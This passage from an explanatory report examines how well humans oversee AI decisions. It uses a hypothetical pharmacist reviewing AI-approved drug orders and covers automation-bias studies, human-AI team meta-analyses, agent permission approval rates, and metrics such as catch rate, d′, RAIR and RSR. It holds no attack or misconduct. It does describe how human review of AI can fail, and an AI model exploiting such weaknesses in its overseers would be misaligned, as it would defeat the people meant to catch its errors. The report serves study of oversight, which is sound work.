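| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Correct drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Both kinds of advice improved the overall result, but false alarms led pharmacists to reject more correct bottles. Pharmacists working alone rejected about 5% of correct bottles, compared with 19% of those that plain advice wrongly marked for rejection.

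The researchers conclude that the certainty chart protected against the more dangerous error, in which the AI approves a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such approvals, so each group made 30 of these decisions, and the groups differed by just two catches (25 against 23). There is stronger evidence that the chart led pharmacists to reject correct bottles. Those who saw it rejected 5.9% of the bottles the AI had rightly approved, compared with 0.8% for those given plain advice, based on 900 decisions per group.

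The task was easier in one respect than reviewing the blood-thinner order, because the pharmacists had everything they needed in front of them, while the hypothetical pharmacist has to look for the kidney result.

### Following wrong advice

Much of the concern about automation bias in medicine rests on a 2023 mammography experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

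When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how often the radiologists would have misjudged the same 12 images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias it found, but warns against applying the numbers directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

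A 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans. The AI had marked harmless variations as suspicious on some of these scans. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Both studies suggest that experience helps, but their results differ on whether it is enough, and nine readers are too few to settle the question.

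Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial of 44 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-4o while diagnosing six written cases. They described the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group received the model's ordinary recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, although nobody had to use the recommendations.

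Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and still act on bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, some classified a breast image correctly but followed the AI's wrong recommendation about what to do next. A pharmacist might notice that the patient's kidneys are failing and still leave the order approved. She would pass a test that measured only whether she noticed the problem.

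The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which AI made consultants faster and more productive on tasks it could do well. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were correct less often than those who didn't, by 19 percentage points. The review also cites a study in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

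Reviewers are sometimes more skeptical of an AI than of a colleague. In many breast-screening programs, two readers assess each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second reading after an AI with second reading after a radiologist. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

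### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed alone and together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

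People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator does at a review interface that requires approval.

The result depended strongly on who was better at the task:

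- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).
- Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks and produced both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

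The pharmacists may have succeeded partly because they were more accurate than the AI. The AI gave correct advice in 82 of 100 checks, pharmacists alone were right 91% of the time, and together they reached 93% to 94%. The researchers had deliberately made the AI worse so that its errors would appear often enough to study. The actual model was 98% accurate, and pharmacists reviewing its advice might have made the final decisions less accurate than the model alone. A developer who tests an interface with a weakened AI could therefore find a benefit that disappears with the real one.

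The type of task also mattered in the meta-analysis. The average effect of combining people with AI was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they do when approving or holding an order. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

Researchers have questioned how general the overall loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no effect on average.

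Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, raise a different objection. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was unreliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies with feedback, but the evidence was tentative, and no study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

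If feedback matters, a pharmacist who seldom hears about the errors she missed might learn less about the AI's weaknesses in a year of working with it than a participant in an experiment learns in an afternoon.

The gap remains with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have missed studies or misread numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

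Review can be worthwhile even when the human and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Gaube and colleagues treat synergy, where the pair outperforms both, as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above catching errors and taking over when the AI fails. Suppose the AI wrongly approves 20 of 1,000 orders, and the pharmacist catches 10 of them but also holds 30 safe orders. Wrong decisions rise from 20 to 40, so the hospital should drop her review if only accuracy matters. The hospital may still want it if the 10 unsafe doses could have killed someone and the 30 safe ones arrived a few minutes late.

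### Where review improved results

A 2026 cardiology trial was more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed difficult cases with help from AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented information, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these, and cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The trial did not test AMIE alone, so it cannot show whether the cardiologists' review improved on the model's own work. The 6.5% also includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, so it could leave out convincing ones.

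Dividing the work between people and AI may be more effective than asking a person to check everything. In MASAI, a large Swedish breast-screening trial, the AI sorted mammograms by risk, and most low-risk images went to one radiologist instead of two. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites this trial among the evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% without reducing detection. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided a task, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

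A hospital could let the AI release routine orders and have a pharmacist review every high-risk drug order for a patient with changing kidney function. The pharmacist would then review fewer orders, and a larger share of them would deserve her attention.

### Rare errors and long shifts

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

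Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read the same set of mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a test session where half of the cases were cancers, and 30% when the researchers mixed the cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

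After a long run of normal cases, people seem to give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they say something is wrong. Both habits are reasonable when nearly every case is normal. A developer should expect both from a pharmacist whose AI is usually right, although these two experiments tested visual search without AI advice.

The prevalence effect can make the catch rate fall as the AI improves. Suppose one AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and the operator catches 90, so 10 get through. A better AI makes 2 errors in 1,000 decisions and the operator catches 1, so 1 gets through. The better AI is safer, even though the catch rate has fallen from 90% to 50%. But a developer who measured the 90% rate when errors were frequent could not honestly advertise it for a system whose errors are rare.

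The pharmacists' experiment may have this weakness, because nearly a quarter of its bottles held the wrong drug, whereas Lester and colleagues put dispensing errors at 1.5% of prescriptions in practice.

Attention may also fade during a long session, which Lester and colleagues attribute to fatigue, overload or monotony. They note that the average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. Their study visit lasted about an hour, so the study provides little evidence about attention at the end of a night shift.

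A trial in England's breast-screening program suggests that attention doesn't always decline as people work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied about 1.2 million women in the program, where two readers examined each batch of mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader read the images in the opposite order, so that the two would not be tired for the same ones. This made no significant difference to the number of cancers they found. Developers can't assume from this that pharmacists stay alert for twelve hours, since screening readers work in batches and can take breaks. But the result does give developers reason to measure performance late in a shift before building reminders or enforced breaks into the interface.

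### Loss of skill

A person who reviews AI decisions for months may become worse at making those decisions alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

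A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but its cause is uncertain because the study was observational and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout the same months. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but workload or the mix of patients may have changed in other ways. Three months of data also cannot distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary habit. A doctor used to an AI pointing out polyps may search less actively when it is switched off, and recover after a few weeks without it.

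The finding is another reason not to rely on pharmacists' record from before the hospital introduced the AI. If they lose practice at checking orders from scratch, that record becomes a worse guide to their current skill each year, and a validation test with recently trained pharmacists would not reveal the decline. The hospital could instead have pharmacists regularly check some orders without AI advice, and compare the results over time.

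### Explanations, confidence displays and forced pauses

Designers have tried many ways to make people follow AI advice only when it is right, with mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this directly. The methods helped in 7, made matters worse in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the review is a poor guide to what specialists would do.

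Explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it is right. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI's verdict was wrong for six of the alerts. One group saw only the verdict, another could explore a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the evidence.

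Participants' accuracy was 62% with the AI's verdict alone, 74% with the dashboard's explanations and 71% with the chatbot's. Always agreeing with the AI would have scored 70%, so the higher accuracy with explanations may not mean that people reviewed its decisions better. When participants had the right answer before using the interface and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. Participants still rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard.

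Results across many studies are less clear. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that comparison does not show whether people caught more of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues offer a possible reason for the disagreement. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its margin of error included zero. Explanations may help only after feedback has taught people which ones to distrust.

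**Confidence displays** have a similarly uneven record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the pharmacists' experiment, the certainty chart reduced the damage from false alarms but made people reject more correct bottles. People also decided faster with the chart than with plain advice in most situations. Whether the chart would be worth using in the hypothetical hospital would depend on how many safe doses the hospital is willing to delay to stop one unsafe dose. A confidence display also can't warn the pharmacist about an error when the AI is confident in its wrong answer.

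*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested with 19 veterinary radiologists whether recording a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's answer protects a person's independent judgment. Those who did this agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were no better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked people for their own answers before showing them the AI's. Many review interfaces, including the pharmacist's screen, show the AI's decision from the start. Those results could therefore make operators look more independent than they will be at work.

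Forced pauses make quick agreement harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to answer first, and others had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy demanding mental work. On a busy ward, a 30-second delay on every order would probably cause complaints and perhaps workarounds. A pause only for high-risk drugs seems easier to defend, but would still need testing with pharmacists.

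### Approving agents' actions and AI-written code

An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before a step that could do harm. In *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests.

A high approval rate is consistent with careless approval but doesn't prove it. If 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 95%. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people approve, which can't be calculated from a log of clicks until someone has worked out which requests were harmful. Anthropic built a mode in which an automated classifier could take over many of the decisions, to reduce the fatigue from repeated requests.

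Experienced users also move from approving steps to monitoring the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have given the agent harder work that needed more correction. The data come from Anthropic's own product and show how often people intervened, but not how often they should have.

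People seem to be more selective about code than about permission requests. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers working on their own software projects accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions. They were experts who knew those projects well, and their tools are now out of date, so other programmers using newer agents may accept far more.

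Even a rejection rate that high does not show that the developers caught the faults that mattered. They might have rejected clumsy code and accepted neat code with a security flaw. To find out, a researcher would have to place known faults in the suggestions and count how many the developers missed.

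## What should a study of a review interface measure?

A study of the pharmacist's screen should first count how often pharmacists accept or reject the AI's right and wrong decisions. To know which decisions were wrong, the team must either have experts judge every order or plant the errors itself. Other measures, such as time per order or trust ratings, can help explain these counts but cannot replace them.

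### Counting errors and weighing harm

Suppose the AI approves 1,000 orders, and 50 of them are unsafe. Pharmacists hold 30 of the 50 unsafe orders and needlessly hold 38 of the 950 safe ones. The team can calculate four results:

- Catch rate = unsafe approvals held ÷ all unsafe approvals = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%.
- False override rate = safe approvals held ÷ all safe approvals = 38 ÷ 950 = 4%.
- Team accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all decisions = (30 + 912) ÷ 1,000 = 94.2%.
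- Harm-weighted loss = (missed unsafe orders × their weight) + (needless holds × their weight). If a missed unsafe order counts 10 and a needless hold counts 1, the loss is 20 × 10 + 38 × 1 = 238.

Without the pharmacists, the AI would make 50 errors, an accuracy of 95%. With them, there are 58 errors, of which 20 are missed unsafe orders and 38 are needless holds. The review still reduces the loss from 500 to 238, because the pharmacists stop 30 unsafe doses while causing 38 delays. A hospital that went by accuracy would wrongly stop the review, because accuracy gives a late dose the same weight as an overdose.

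The weights are a judgment about harm, and the 10 used here is only an example. The pharmacists prevent 30 missed unsafe orders and cause 38 needless holds, so their review reduces the loss if a missed unsafe order is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless hold (38 ÷ 30). Few hospitals would dispute that it is. When the result is closer, the team should report it for a range of weights, and it should always choose the weights before seeing the data. It could also give each unsafe order its own weight, since one overdose may cause a bruise and another a fatal bleed.

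The researchers also have to decide what counts as a catch. A hold that arrives after the nurse has given the dose should count as a miss. In exam grading, a lecturer may notice that the AI's grade of 6 is wrong and change it to 7 when the right grade is 9. Rejecting the wrong grade raises the catch rate, but team accuracy does not improve because the final grade is still wrong.

Researchers often use other names for these measures. "Over-reliance" usually means accepting wrong advice, so its rate is 100% minus the catch rate. "Under-reliance" means rejecting right advice, which is the false override rate. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and 13 over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. If a study leaves out under-reliance, a screen that makes pharmacists hold far too much could still score well.

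Team accuracy and loss also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the hospital's real AI approves only 2 unsafe orders in 1,000, and pharmacists still catch 60% of them and needlessly hold 4% of the rest. On average, they would prevent 1.2 unsafe doses and cause about 40 needless holds. With the same weights, the loss would rise from 20 without review to 48 with it. Review would reduce the loss only if a missed unsafe order were more than about 33 times as bad as a needless hold, which may well be true of a blood thinner. A developer should report the two rates separately and calculate the loss for the error frequency expected in use. The calculated loss is still an approximation, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

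### Sensitivity and willingness to hold

A higher catch rate can mean that pharmacists have become better at recognizing unsafe orders, or only that they hold more orders of every kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for studying how people detect an AI's errors.

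In the standard version of the theory, every order arouses some degree of suspicion in the pharmacist. Unsafe orders usually arouse more than safe ones, but the two groups overlap, and suspicion in each follows a bell curve of the same width. She holds an order when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to hold orders.

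The formulas use z, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve:

- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)
- c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

z is about 0.25 for a catch rate of 60% and about −1.75 for a false override rate of 4%. Sensitivity is therefore 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0, and the criterion is −½ × (0.25 − 1.75) = 0.75. These pharmacists can tell unsafe orders from safe ones fairly well, but they need quite strong evidence before they hold an order.

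The theory also predicts what would happen to the same 1,000 orders if the team changed the screen. The counts below are rounded.

| | d′ | c | Unsafe orders held (of 50) | Safe orders held (of 950) | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Original screen | 2.0 | 0.75 | 30 | 38 | 58 | 238 |
| Pharmacists more willing to hold | 2.0 | 0.25 | 39 | 100 | 111 | 210 |
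| Pharmacists less willing to hold | 2.0 | 1.5 | 15 | 6 | 41 | 356 |
| Pharmacists better at telling orders apart | 2.5 | 0.75 | 35 | 22 | 37 | 172 |

A red banner urging caution might make pharmacists more willing to hold orders, while showing the latest kidney result in each row might help them tell unsafe orders from safe ones. If the developer reported only the catch rate, the banner would look better because pharmacists would catch 39 unsafe orders with it and 35 with the kidney result, but it would also cause 78 more needless holds. A screen that discouraged holding would score higher on accuracy than both the original screen and the AI alone, even though 35 of the 50 unsafe orders would reach patients, so reporting only accuracy would also be misleading.

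*Beyond Recommender* (2024) shows this kind of pattern in an experiment where the AI recommended an answer, supplied an analysis, or played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and the recommender did the reverse. Both effects look like changes in people's willingness to depart from the AI. When the AI performed poorly, the analyst role reduced both kinds of error, which looks more like an improvement in sensitivity. The researchers measured reliance, so this signal-detection reading is an interpretation.

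The theory assumes that the curves have the same width, but one catch rate and one false override rate are not enough to check this. The team could check it by asking pharmacists to rate how suspicious each order is. The formulas also fail if a pharmacist catches every unsafe order or none, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when each pharmacist sees only a few unsafe orders, and analysts then have to apply a correction or combine data from several people.

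A pharmacist who never opens the laboratory panel has no evidence to weigh, so her threshold hardly matters. A low d′ could mean either that she missed the information or that she misjudged it. A log of the panels she opened would help to distinguish the two.

Someone must also be able to tell which decisions were wrong. Langer and colleagues argue that the theory can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but only if researchers first choose a standard of fairness. Exam grading has a similar difficulty, because experienced lecturers may disagree about the right grade. The team would need a rule, such as treating a grade as wrong only if it is outside the range several lecturers gave.

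### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the operator agrees with the AI. In the example, pharmacists leave 932 of 1,000 approvals in place, an agreement rate of 93%. If they had held 68 orders at random, the agreement rate would be the same, but they would have caught only three or four of the 50 unsafe orders. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses agreement and the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right, so the experiment also measures accuracy in the cases of initial disagreement.

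In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose two measures of such reliance. Each participant makes an initial decision, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched to right advice after a wrong first judgment ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a right judgment against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice.

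Suppose a pharmacist's first judgment is wrong on 20 orders that the AI gets right, and she corrects 14 of them after seeing its advice. Her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 70%. On another 10 orders she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her judgment on 6, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 60%. A single accuracy figure would not show how often she accepted good advice or how often bad advice misled her.

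RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. When Nguyen and colleagues added explanations to an AI's verdicts on drone alerts, RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.50 with a dashboard and to 0.48 with a chatbot, while RSR fell sharply with both. A developer who reported only RAIR could present those explanations as a success.

RAIR and RSR both omit cases in which the person's first judgment matched the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The omission is serious for a safety claim, because if the pharmacist and the AI both overlook the failing kidneys, the patient gets the blood thinner and neither measure changes. A developer can use RAIR and RSR to explain a catch rate, but should not publish them instead of the catch rate.

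They also require a judgment made before the person sees the advice. Without one, the team cannot know whether the AI misled the pharmacist or she would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues note that this difference matters ethically. But on the hospital's screen, the pharmacist sees the AI's approval from the start. If the study makes her assess each order first, she must check the patient's record, which she might neglect to do on a ward. In *Who Goes First?*, the experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional opinion agreed with the AI less often, which gives some reason for concern.

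One solution is to study the two questions separately. The main test would use the real workflow and measure the catch rate and false override rate. In a smaller second session, pharmacists would judge new orders before seeing the AI's decision, and the team would use RAIR and RSR to find out why errors got through. Another solution is to have a comparable group of pharmacists judge the same orders without the AI. This shows how often people would have been right unaided, but not which individual pharmacists the AI misled.

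In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual way of measuring reliance by counting can give contradictory results. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to have followed the AI too little, yet most of its errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that it followed the AI too much. Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it, and measure both by the losses the mistakes cause.

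Suppose a pharmacist's first judgment differs from the AI's on 100 orders. Of these, 70 are routine, and the AI is right on 63 of them. The other 30 are for patients with kidney disease, and the pharmacist is right on 27 of them. Always following the AI would give 66 correct decisions. Following it only on routine orders would give 90, so the best reliance level is 70%. She does follow the AI 70 times, but on 60 routine orders and 10 kidney orders. If the AI is right as often on the orders she picks as on others of the same type, she makes 74 correct decisions. She has followed the AI as often as she should, but gained only 8 correct decisions over always following it, out of a possible 24. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would not address the problem, because she needs to know which orders it handles badly.

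### Time, workload and questionnaires

Time per order can support a claim that the screen saves work, but only if the study also shows that the catch rate has not fallen. A pharmacist who approves an order in three seconds may have recognized it as routine or only skimmed it. The time from an unsafe approval to the hold is more closely related to safety, because it determines whether the hold comes before the dose.

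The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a common workload questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. It can show that one version of a screen feels more demanding than another in the same kind of session. But there is no general score below which a workload is safe, and a low score can come from a pharmacist who finds reviewing orders easy because she has stopped checking them. Her rating of her own performance also cannot reflect errors she did not notice.

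Researchers can measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, hiding the screen and asking the participant what is happening. They might ask the pharmacist which patients' kidney function has worsened since midnight. Good answers would support a claim that the screen keeps her informed, but not a claim that she acts on what she knows. The question may also prompt her to check kidney results for the rest of the session, so the team should ask it late or in a separate test. Gaube and colleagues consider situation awareness necessary for a person to take over safely from an AI that has failed. Measuring it would be more important if the developer claimed that pharmacists can take over during an outage.

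Trust questionnaires are harder to interpret, because high trust is good only if the AI deserves it. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) treats warranted trust, which includes the ability to judge when to rely on an output and when to reject it, as central to oversight. A general trust rating cannot measure that ability. In the drone experiment, participants' average trust was almost the same with the chatbot (4.23) as with the dashboard (4.20), and they rated their understanding slightly higher with the chatbot. But they abandoned correct judgments for wrong advice more often with the chatbot.

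Some questionnaires ask about reliance itself. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a dashboard and a chatbot for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", meaning people's stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. This may help predict whether staff will accept a new tool, but it does not show whether they will reject its wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

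Usability questionnaires have a narrower purpose. The System Usability Scale, for example, converts people's responses to ten statements about a system's ease of use into a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage of successful tasks. A score of 85 could support the claim that pharmacists found the screen easy to use, but not a claim about the errors they catch.

These measures are still worth collecting in moderation. If the catch rate is poor, ratings of frustration or a log of unopened panels may help the team find the cause. But each questionnaire takes time that pharmacists could spend reviewing orders, so the team should add one only if it has a use for the answers.

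### Choosing the comparison

A catch rate of 60% may be an improvement or a decline, depending on what the hospital had before. The developer's claim determines the comparison:

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Review by pharmacists makes the AI's decisions safer | AI with pharmacists against AI alone |
| The hospital is safer with the AI than without it | AI with pharmacists against pharmacists alone |
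| Pharmacists and the AI do better together than either does alone | AI with pharmacists against the better of the two alone |
| The new screen helps pharmacists catch more errors | New screen against old screen, with the same AI and comparable orders |
| Pharmacists catch at least a stated share of errors | Measured catch rate against a threshold set in advance |

The comparison with the AI alone is the natural test of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) interprets effective human oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The comparison also requires no additional participants, because the developer already knows which of the AI's decisions were wrong and can calculate its errors and loss.

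A comparison with pharmacists working alone has to include the orders that the AI sent back to doctors. Suppose the hospital had 1,200 orders in total, and the AI sent back 200 before the pharmacists reviewed its 1,000 approvals. Of those 200 orders, 150 were unsafe and 50 were safe. A comparable group of pharmacists checks all 1,200 orders without the AI. With the same weights as before, the results might be:

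| Who decides | Unsafe orders stopped (of 200) | Safe orders stopped (of 1,000) | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 140 | 40 | 100 | 640 |
| AI alone | 150 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| AI, then pharmacists | 180 | 88 | 108 | 288 |

If the study had tested only the AI's 1,000 approvals, it would have left out the 150 unsafe orders the AI stopped, which would have made the AI look much less useful than it was.

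The table also shows why a developer has to name both the measure and the comparison. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. This team fails that test on number of errors, since it makes 108 and the person and the AI each make 100 alone, but it easily passes on harm-weighted loss.

None of these three results shows that the screen itself helped. The pharmacists might have caught the same 30 unsafe approvals on the hospital's old screen or on a printed list. To show that the design helped, the developer has to compare two interfaces while keeping the AI, the kind of operator and the difficulty of the orders the same. If the AI changes along with the screen, researchers can't tell which one caused a change in the results.

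A new screen can be better than the old one and still not be good enough. If the catch rate rose from 40% to 60%, pharmacists would still let through two of every five unsafe approvals. A hospital that needs a minimum level of safety should therefore ask for the new screen's catch rate and false override rate, as well as how much they differ from the old screen's.

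## How should the study be run, and with how many operators and cases?

Two kinds of study can produce evidence about the pharmacist's screen. A validation test is meant to find faults in the design, and 15 pharmacists may be enough for it. A performance study estimates how often pharmacists catch the AI's errors, and may need several times as many. The two are easy to confuse because in both, pharmacists work through a queue of orders at the screen.

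### Why FDA asks for 15 participants

FDA's minimum of 15 people per user group rests on research into how quickly a test uncovers problems. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people on one program, a weekly timesheet. She then drew random groups from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each group had run into. FDA reproduces her results for 100 groups of each size:

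| People in the group | Problems found by the worst group | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

With five people, the share of problems found depends heavily on luck, and some groups of that size found 99%. Going from 15 people to 30 raises the average share by less than two percentage points. FDA therefore treats 15 as a practical minimum, and warns that some types of device may need more.

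The 97% is the share of problems that at least one person in the group encountered, not a success rate. If one pharmacist in 15 overlooks the kidney result, the test has found that problem, even if the other 14 see it. The figure also leaves out any problem that none of the 60 people encountered, and it comes from a timesheet, which has little in common with a queue of medication orders.

FDA does not claim that 15 participants is a statistically correct number. Formulas for the number of participants usually assume that every participant is equally likely to encounter a given problem, that the researcher knows this likelihood, and that encountering one problem does not affect the chance of encountering another. The agency says none of these assumptions reflects the real world. A study needs more participants when the problems are subtle or the users are skilled.

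Even under those assumptions, 15 people can miss many flaws. The chance that at least one of them reveals a flaw is 96% if it affects one user in five, 54% if it affects one in 20, and 14% if it affects one in 100.

Validation tests are used to find the causes of errors, and FDA says they are not meant to measure how often errors occur. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews show that the menu confused them, and two others who made no error mention the same menu. This is enough to show that the menu needs work, whether the true error rate is 10% or 30%, so the manufacturer redesigns it and tests again.

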